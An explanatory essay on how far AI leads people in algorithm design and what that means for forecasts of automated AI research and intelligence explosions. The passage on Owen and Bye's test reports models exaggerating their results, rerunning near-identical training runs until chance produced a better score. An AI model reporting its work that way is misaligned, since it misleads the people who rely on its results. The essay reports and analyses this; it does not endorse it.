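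Other people also had useful ideas. On 17 November, about six weeks after the refutation, Chan and colleagues published a different algorithm for 3SUM that avoids matrix multiplication and takes about five pages to explain. It treats each number as the set of places where its binary form has a 1. In binary, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010. They have no 1 in the same place, so adding them involves no carrying, and the sum, 111, has a 1 wherever either number has one. Adding them therefore combines two sets that do not overlap. Most pairs of numbers do overlap, so the algorithm randomly scrambles all the numbers in a way that preserves sums, and repeats this until any solution has probably appeared without an overlap at least once.

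Once the problem is in this form, solving it requires a fast way to count such combinations for selected sets only. Andreas Björklund and three colleagues had published one in 2010 for a different purpose. Jesper Nederlof told Chan and colleagues that he had described ideas similar to their reduction in an unpublished note for a workshop in 2022. So two unpublished notes by different people contained parts of two different routes to a result that most of the field thought impossible.

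This second route makes the result look easier than the first did, but it doesn't suggest that people were any closer to finding it. The technique from 2010 had been in print for 16 years, and five pages would have connected it to one of the best-known problems in the field. Nobody wrote them, most likely because hardly anybody believed a faster algorithm existed. Once people knew otherwise, they moved fast and went further than the specialists had expected. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had explained why they could not speed up k-SUM, the version of the problem with k numbers, for any k above 3. Chan and colleagues' method does so for every odd k. The work after October therefore fits the pointing reading, even though the work before it gives the compression reading its best support. The episode is also a reason to be cautious when anyone judges how close a field is to a result,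 since two leading experts misjudged by a few weeks how far off this one was.

### When two discoverers arrive together

Independent discovery is the strongest evidence that people would soon have found a result anyway. In 1961, the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that multiple discoveries, in which several people find the same thing independently, are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries made by one person would have been multiples if other researchers hadn't stopped working on the problem when they heard it was solved. On this view, we should assume by default that somebody else would eventually have found any given result, including one found by AI.

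Ellenberg and Gijswijt independently reached the cap set result three days apart, so people would soon have found it even without one of them. The 3SUM result had no comparable independent discovery. Akmal and Nederlof had both written down relevant ideas, but Akmal stopped because his attempts had failed, more than three years before the result was announced. His abandoned work is weaker evidence that people would soon have found the result than a rival proof interrupted by the news would be. Merton's argument also doesn't establish how long the wait would have been, and the compression reading is right only if it would have been short.

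AI has now produced a multiple discovery, the two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. If two groups of people had done this, it would be good evidence that the field was ready and that a third group would have followed. Two AI systems support that conclusion much less, because they are so alike. Companies train them by similar methods on much of the same text, so they are likely to know the same papers and miss the same things. They also become more capable at about the same time, which can by itself make their discoveries coincide, so the coincidence is mostly evidence of what AI can now do rather than of the field's readiness.

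The two companies may have influenced each other's choice of problem, too. The 3SUM refutation had been public for 11 days when Anthropic's model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm. By then, anyone choosing what to try next knew that two hypotheses of the same kind had just been refuted.

The agreement shows that the published literature contained enough for a system of this kind to work with, but not that people were close. Anthropic wrote on the page where it posted its proof that people understood "some parts" of the text, so even the people who released it had not yet followed all of it.

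## How large is AI's lead in algorithm design?

AI is well ahead of people on problems where a program can check the answer and each attempt costs little. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems, which took an average of about three hours each of the equivalent of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid service, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. People are still ahead in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents two questions that researchers had already answered in unpublished papers. Those researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

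### Four measures that disagree

Nobody can observe the counterfactual lead, so people estimate it from other quantities. OpenAI's algorithm for multiplying matrices with exponent 9/4 shows how far the estimates can differ. It was part of the October release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) worked out that release's costs and success rate in *On mass-produced math*.

| Measure | Value for the 9/4 algorithm | How AI's lead looks |
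|---|---|---|
| Release-to-match time | 21 days from the public release to Shpilka's version | Short |
| AI's gain against the follow-ups' | Exponent lowered by 0.121, against no further reduction | Very large |
| Cost to reproduce | Roughly $100 to $1,000, if it was a typical result | Large, unless the problem was easy |
| Share of attempted problems solved | 372 of about 4,000 in the whole release | Patchy |

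Shpilka's version came quickly because Shpilka had OpenAI's proof to work from. OpenAI's November proof rules out any exponent below 9/4, so the follow-ups could not have lowered the exponent, and that comparison would look just as lopsided if the algorithm had been easy to find. A low cost can mean either that the model is very capable or that the problem was easy. The share of problems solved measures how the model did across a long list, and is little evidence of its lead on any one problem.

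One can also compare the gain with the field's earlier pace. People lowered the exponent by about 0.0043 in the 40 years after 1986, with some help from AlphaEvolve at the end. At that pace, lowering it by another 0.121 would have taken more than 1,100 years. That figure isn't realistic, because one new idea can lower the exponent more than decades of refinement. But the comparison has an advantage over release-to-match time because it uses only what people had done before they saw the answer.

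Counting discoveries across a whole field avoids relying on a single case. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from the evaluation group METR, does this for software security flaws and finds that people reported them much faster in 2026 than in 2025. AI is credited in most of the extra reports for two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, but in only a small share of those for Firefox and Microsoft's products. The rise was generally smaller for more severe flaws, which fits the view that AI adds more minor discoveries than major ones.

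### People with AI against unreleased AI

Kauers and Moosbauer beat AlphaTensor in three days using an ordinary search program, so the delay measured AI's lead over people working without AI. Researchers who write follow-ups now often use AI themselves. *AI in math*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The true shares are probably higher, since some authors will not have mentioned using AI.

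A short delay in late 2026 therefore measures how fast people with public AI tools can catch up with a company's internal model. The delay will tend to shrink as the public tools improve, even if AI's advantage over people without them is growing.

OpenAI's October results came from an unreleased model. In such cases, AI's lead over unaided people is the internal model's lead over public models plus the public models' lead over people without AI. This first lead can disappear as soon as the company releases its model. Vassilevska Williams's experiment with the old 3SUM notes suggests that the internal model's lead is sometimes already small, at least when an expert gives the public model good hints.

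Outsiders also can't rerun an unreleased model to see how often it solves the same problem, and they may not know when it first solved it. The time between a result's release and others matching it leaves out any time the company spent checking the result or holding it back.

### OpenAI's October release

Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) and Leech and colleagues both count 722 papers on 372 problems, though some accounts give 712 papers. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9.3% of them. OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234 problems, which is just under 6% of those attempted. The model settled special cases for another 27% of the 372.

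Fortnow wrote that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs.

The results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples. The rest prove or disprove general statements, so most of the release did not come from searching for one object with the right properties.

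*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses 1 to 20 million tokens and costs, very roughly, $100 to $1,000. A theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function came from a different procedure and probably cost far more.

That estimate covers only successful attempts. If failed attempts cost the same, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. Anthropic paid the researchers in a recent study $150 an hour, and at that rate even $11,000 buys less than two weeks of one person's work. These figures are rough, though. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a token cost of roughly $2,000 for ten results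 that OpenAI announced in the summer. The wording could mean the total for all ten, but Willison took it as the cost of each.

Fortnow mentions the success rate of under 10% as a caveat, and it does show that the model can't solve every problem it is given. But people had solved none of these problems, so a comparison with people on this list favours AI. That comparison is unfair to people, because a list of open problems leaves out everything they have already solved. The rate also depends heavily on who draws up the list. Leech and colleagues note that it was 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

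### Practical gains and a contest with researchers

AlphaEvolve has produced some of the clearest practical gains. In 2025, DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made a kernel, a small program that runs on Google's AI chips, 23% faster, and that this cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller than the speedup because, as these figures imply, the kernel took only about 5% of training time. If a step takes 5.3 of every 100 hours and then runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes 4.3 hours, and the total falls to 99.

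In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported further results. AlphaEvolve made Google's Spanner database write 20% less data to storage for the same user requests. In two days, it also found better rules for managing a cache (a store of data kept for fast access), a task that had taken people months of concerted effort. Some gains outside Google were larger. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made some of its chemistry models about four times as fast. Google's engineers may have left less room for improvement in their own code, but Google chose which successes to report and did not say how often AlphaEvolve failed.

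*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared AI agents with people more directly. The task was to train small open models to show less of a fault such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each of ten faults, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed.

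Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the AI closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, according to Anthropic. In an earlier study of a different training problem, Anthropic reported that agents closed 97% of a similar gap for about $18,000, starting from a human-tuned baseline.

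The comparison favored the AI, because people submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring added to this advantage. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product. A method that closes 60% of the gap on each benchmark scores 60%, but one that closes 90%, 90% and 0% scores zero. An agent that gets a zero can fix the weak spot and try again, which people could not do. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

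Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can produce far more promising methods than people can, which people can then refine. The costs support this conclusion. Running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960 at their rate of $4 per agent-hour, excluding the processors used for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200 and yields a single idea.

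They also tested whether a human idea helps an agent by starting 30 runs from one human idea each. These runs did about as well as 30 runs without one. The agents already had a survey of the published literature, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods followed one published approach. Akmal's notes on 3SUM made a much bigger difference, probably because they contained an unpublished idea.

Other tests on scored tasks also favour AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. But an agent can improve a score without a new idea. When the AI company Prime Intellect had agents without internet access look for faster ways to train a small language model, no run produced a fundamentally new method.

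### Can AI match a human discovery?

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reversed the usual comparison and tested whether AI could match a recent result by people. That result was SDPO, a training method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

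On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method achieved 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models' write-ups exaggerated the results. When the models made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 identical runs will average almost two points above the mean. The same effect inflates the best score from 150 attempts in Chen and colleagues' study, although their best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

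GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. This suggests that the idea was hard to carry out as well as to find. By contrast, people have often matched an AI result within weeks of reading it.

The test covers only one discovery, and it sets a high bar because SDPO was successful enough to publish. Most people who try to invent a training method would probably not match it either.

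Newer models still have plenty of room to improve on AI research tasks. In December 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 models on 45 such tasks, allowing 12 processor-hours per attempt. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score. On pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. But the best possible score can be something like 100% accuracy, which may be out of anyone's reach. Without scores for people, these results don't show whether AI or people are better at the tasks.

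### Research that only experts can grade

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on questions that have no score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission, and gave overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

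The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours, they gave up their most ambitious aims, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Dozens of rounds of AI-generated reviews pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways.

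The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on the question, and nobody knows how a human team new to the subject would have done in six days. However, some of their complaints, such as that conclusions did not follow from the evidence, would count against any paper, however little time it took.

### Why the lead depends on the task

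The table orders the main tests by how easily someone can tell a good answer from a bad one.

| Test | How people judge the result | Outcome for AI |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | Measured speed | 23% faster than before |
| OpenAI's open problems | Proof, 42% with a complete Lean check | Results on 372 of about 4,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | Benchmarks, with short training runs | Beat the best human idea on all seven faults |
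| Owen and Bye | Benchmarks, with inspection for inflated scores | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Review by experts on the question | Both papers rejected |

A reliable check lets a model fail often without wasting much expert time. Suppose an expert needs one day to judge an attempt at an open problem. Judging 4,000 attempts would take one person about 16 years, and more than 90% of that time would be spent on failures. A proof checker can do most of that work, so a model that usually fails is still very useful. Without a checker, the same model could take up more expert time than it saves, particularly if the failures are hard to spot in its write-ups.

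A score also helps an agent choose what to try next. Chen and colleagues' agents could see after half an hour whether a change had helped. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments learned from their reviews that something was wrong, but still had to work out what a better study would look like.

A score is not enough, though. Owen and Bye's task had one, but it was noisy enough for a useless method to look good by chance. Attempts can also take a lot of computing time. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only 30 minutes on one processor, and that harder faults may take many long runs to observe. In mathematics, a model can work through an idea and find its flaw without running an experiment, which may help explain why AI does so well there even though a proof checker doesn't score partial progress.

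People had also done part of the work on the open problems by deciding which questions were worth asking and stating them precisely. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents received a question but had to decide what evidence would answer it, and they did that badly.

AI's lead in algorithm design is probably larger than its lead in research as a whole. Researchers can prove or measure how fast an algorithm is, and the field's best-known questions are precise. In research as a whole, people still have to decide what to study and whether the evidence is good enough.

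## What does the lead imply for forecasts of research automation?

AI's lead in algorithm design is a reason to expect faster research, but how much faster depends mainly on the work that AI does not yet do well. If AI does a fifth of research ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by only 22%. Forecasters can therefore accept the same results in mathematics and still disagree widely, because they differ on how soon AI will take over the remaining work and whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold it back.

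### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose AI makes a share p of research time k times faster. Work that used to take a year then takes 1 − p years for the unchanged part and p/k years for the faster part, so the whole speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It gives these speed-ups:

| Share of research that AI speeds up | k = 10 | k = 100 | k without limit |
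|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| p = 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| p = 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| p = 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When p is small, increasing k has little effect on the overall speed. At p = 0.2, raising k from 10 to 100 increases that speed by about 2%, while keeping k at 10 and raising p to 0.9 more than quadruples it.

Quick follow-ups are evidence about k, but only for problems with a reliable check. OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of AI thinking each. If a specialist had needed three months (about 500 working hours) for one of them, k for that problem would be about 170. A person who matched the result quickly without using it would show that k was smaller. Even if we knew k exactly for every theorem, we still wouldn't know p, which depends on how much of research consists of problems like these.

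Figures from AI companies are better evidence about p. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If AI sped up only that 26%, the company's research and development could become at most 1.35 times as fast. The real gain may well be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead.

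Both quantities change as AI improves. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets AI do more research with the same computing power, which resembles a higher k. It also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, which raises p. If that share falls from 20% to 10%, the maximum speed-up rises from 5 to 10.

The model also assumes that researchers can shift some effort towards tasks that have become quick. For instance, they might test 20 versions of a program instead of thinking hard about which one to write. Amdahl's law leaves out this shift, so it somewhat underestimates the possible speedup. With a moderate amount of shifting (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the maximum speedup for p = 0.2 is 1.56 instead of 1.25.

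### What would each reading imply?

If AI's gains came from neglected problems, the easy ones may run out. Suppose a model can solve 1,000 of a field's open problems, and people solve 50 of these a year. The model might solve all 1,000 in one year, making 20 years of human progress on such problems, and then run out. A forecast that extended that year's pace would be far too high. However, a stronger model can solve more problems. OpenAI's model made no progress on more than 90% of the problems it tried, and its successors can try those again. If neglect explains the gains, we should therefore expect a slowdown only if AI uses up the easy problems faster than better models make other problems easy.

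On the pointing reading, AI finds a direction and people develop it. If people need eight months to find an advance and four to develop it, an AI that finds it in a day makes the whole process about three times as fast. A faster AI would gain almost nothing more, because people would still take four months to develop the advance. This limit is already weakening, since many people who followed up AI results in 2026 also used AI to do so.

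If AI compresses work that people would have done anyway, the counterfactual lead sets the speed-up. Suppose people would need T years to get from one advance to the next, and AI gets there L years sooner each time. The field then moves

T/(T − L)

times as fast. With T = 4 and L = 3, it moves four times as fast, and with L = 1, it moves 1.33 times as fast. It makes no difference to this calculation whether people could have produced every one of the advances. The objection that people would have found a result anyway therefore carries weight in a forecast only if they would have found it soon.

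But the lead has to recur to make research faster. If one result arrives three years early and everything after it takes as long as before, the field is three years ahead but moves no faster. The lead also has to be over people working without AI, and Vassilevska Williams's experiment with the old 3SUM notes did not measure that.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before Google researchers published it in 2017. If an AI had found it in 2015, people might have matched and improved it within weeks, and critics could have called it a combination of known ideas, but it would still have brought the field forward by two years.

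### Algorithms that help find better algorithms

AI research differs from most other fields because its results can improve the researcher. A better training algorithm produces a more capable AI, which may then find an even better one. If this loop is strong enough, it could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes years of progress in months or less.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the loop has to be in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The computing power needed to reach the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

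Their basic model tracks how a 1% rise in efficiency changes the amount of further improvement that researchers find in a year. It does so in two ways:

- Past progress changes how hard the next improvement is to find. In most industries, improvements get harder to find.
- Greater efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements.

The second effect is the product of two elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency contributes 0.4% through the first effect and raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability adds 1% to the improvements found. The total is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. Since this is below 1, improvements do not keep pace with efficiency, and growth slows unless people add more researchers or computing power. If each 1% of capability added 1.4% instead, the total would be 1.1,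 and progress would accelerate by itself.

AI's lead in algorithm design is evidence about that last elasticity, but the theorems of autumn 2026 contribute almost nothing to the loop directly. The fast algorithms for 3-SAT, 3SUM and large matrices are too impractical to use in training AI. AlphaEvolve did contribute slightly, by cutting Gemini's training time by 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop is strong enough yet. For that, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research four times as productive, compared with 2.4 times at 9%. They call the calculation rough because it relies on engineers' reports of how much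 AI helps them, and they note that the gain per point has recently been rising.

Another parameter, the returns to research effort (r), describes what would happen once AI did all the research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total effort spent on it doubles. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

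To see why r = 1 is the dividing line, suppose r = 1.5 and twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next one takes about 79% as long (1.59/2).

| r | Work for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
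|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.79 |
| 1.9 | 1.44 | 0.72 |

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the estimated values and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Those are large assumptions. The estimates come from limited historical data, and r can fall as the best ideas run out. Matrix multiplication is an extreme example. OpenAI lowered the exponent by 0.121 to 9/4, then proved in November that no algorithm can lower it further. Nobody knows how close training algorithms are to a similar limit.

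### Will experiments run short of computing power?

A training method has to be tested in experiments, which use the same scarce chips as the AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches experts at today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

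How much the wait would slow progress depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If it can't replace them at all, adding labour without adding chips gains nothing once the chips are fully in use. A common intermediate assumption is that progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Ten times the labour with the same chips then gives about 3.2 times the progress.

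Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggested that labour can largely replace computing power. A second version, which accounted for the growth of the largest AI models, suggested the opposite. If useful experiments must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest AI models, then when those models become ten times larger, the same chips can run only a tenth as many experiments.

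It is uncertain whether experiments have to grow in that way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. But a full training run can take three months or more, and adding AI researchers doesn't shorten it.

The theorems don't help answer this question, because proving them took no experiments. Claude refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis just by producing text. A forecaster who expects AI research to go as fast as that work did assumes that experiments will not be a bottleneck.

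Direct evidence from one company points towards a substantial speed-up despite the limits. METR spent months studying Anthropic from the inside and found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says METR saw no bottleneck so far that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's (2026) *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

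Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding to how much faster the researchers themselves must be:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
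2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the gain in labour must be the square of that factor, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the gain now has to be higher still, perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But by Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain requires AI to speed up at least 90% of researchers' work, and Anthropic's figure for the share of work that AI does almost alone was 26% in August. A tenfold estimate is therefore too high unless AI also greatly speeds up the work that people still lead, or the share it does almost alone rose sharply in the following two months.

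### Patel, Erdil and METR on timelines

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel recalls that in 2024 a leading model could barely solve any problems in a high school competition. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel also points to use inside AI companies, such as OpenAI, where the heaviest tenth of AI users among researchers went from about $1,000 a day of coding agents at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. That is weaker evidence because it measures what researchers spend on AI rather than what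 they get from it.

Patel expects automated AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years. For a sixfold speed-up with k = 10, AI would have to take on about 93% of the work. Even with no limit on k, it would have to take on 83%. Patel's forecast therefore depends much more on p rising very quickly than on AI getting even better at well-defined problems.

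Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil specifically doubts the software loop, and thinks there is too little evidence that better AI could keep multiplying its own progress with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data.

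Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects today's weaknesses, such as the large amount of data that models need in order to learn, to disappear quickly after that.

Moving from 20% to 50% takes only moderately strong evidence. In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 50% is 1 to 1, so the evidence has to be four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one isn't. Another AI proof of a famous theorem probably wouldn't be that strong, because Erdil can expect AI to keep proving theorems and still doubt the loop. A clear demonstration that AI can make fast progress on training methods without more chips would be much more informative.

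Forecasts can extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If that rate continued, horizons would reach a working month, about 170 hours, within ten months and a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years.

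The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, such an error would move the dates above by only about four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if stronger people did METR's harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

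A larger doubt is that the trend may not cover the work that will hold research back. The tasks behind these horizons have answers that a program can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models could reach a horizon of 2,000 hours on checkable tasks in 2028, and people could still have to choose the research questions.

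### Does success on theorems transfer to machine learning?

Patel thinks the kind of success AI has had matters more in machine learning than in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI can prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel answers that mathematicians prove theorems largely to understand something, while AI companies mostly want whatever trains a better model. An AI company would therefore be pleased with a list of unrelated improvements that added nothing to anyone's understanding, even though such a list would disappoint a mathematician. Finding such improvements also takes persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring subjects, which are the strengths AI has shown on open problems.

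Machine learning also has good scores. During pre-training, a program can automatically measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Improvements often spread beyond the task that inspired them. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) notes that researchers invented the transformer for translation and later found that it could generate images.

Even improving the data may not require experts from outside the field. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data accounted for more of the progress in pre-training than model design did. The datasets improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial text, which machine learning researchers produce themselves.

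Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that choosing the metric is most of the work. A model trained to raise a score will exploit any gap between the score and what people want, so someone has to turn a vague aim into a measure that is hard to exploit. METR's test supports Wu, because the models failed to design an evaluation, which is the same task. The measures Patel suggested, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, also came from a person.

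A score can also be accurate but too narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI rapidly gets better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving at much else. The loop could then speed up some kinds of algorithm design and stall on others, or run quickly inside AI companies with little effect on the rest of the economy.

Once somebody has proved that an algorithm is fast for every large input, nobody needs to retest it at a larger size. But a training method that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, and training scores are noisy. These problems may partly explain why AI achieved only 15% of the gain from a recent human training method in Epoch AI's test. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

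AI's lead will most likely carry over to only part of AI research. Writing faster kernels and filtering data can be scored easily and reliably, so the lead should extend to them, and it has begun to. Choosing what to measure and judging which small-scale results will hold at full scale are closer to the work that AI still does badly. Outsiders do not know how AI companies' research divides between these two kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask the companies to publish what share of their technical advances AI produces, and how they split their research spending between people, experiments and running AI.
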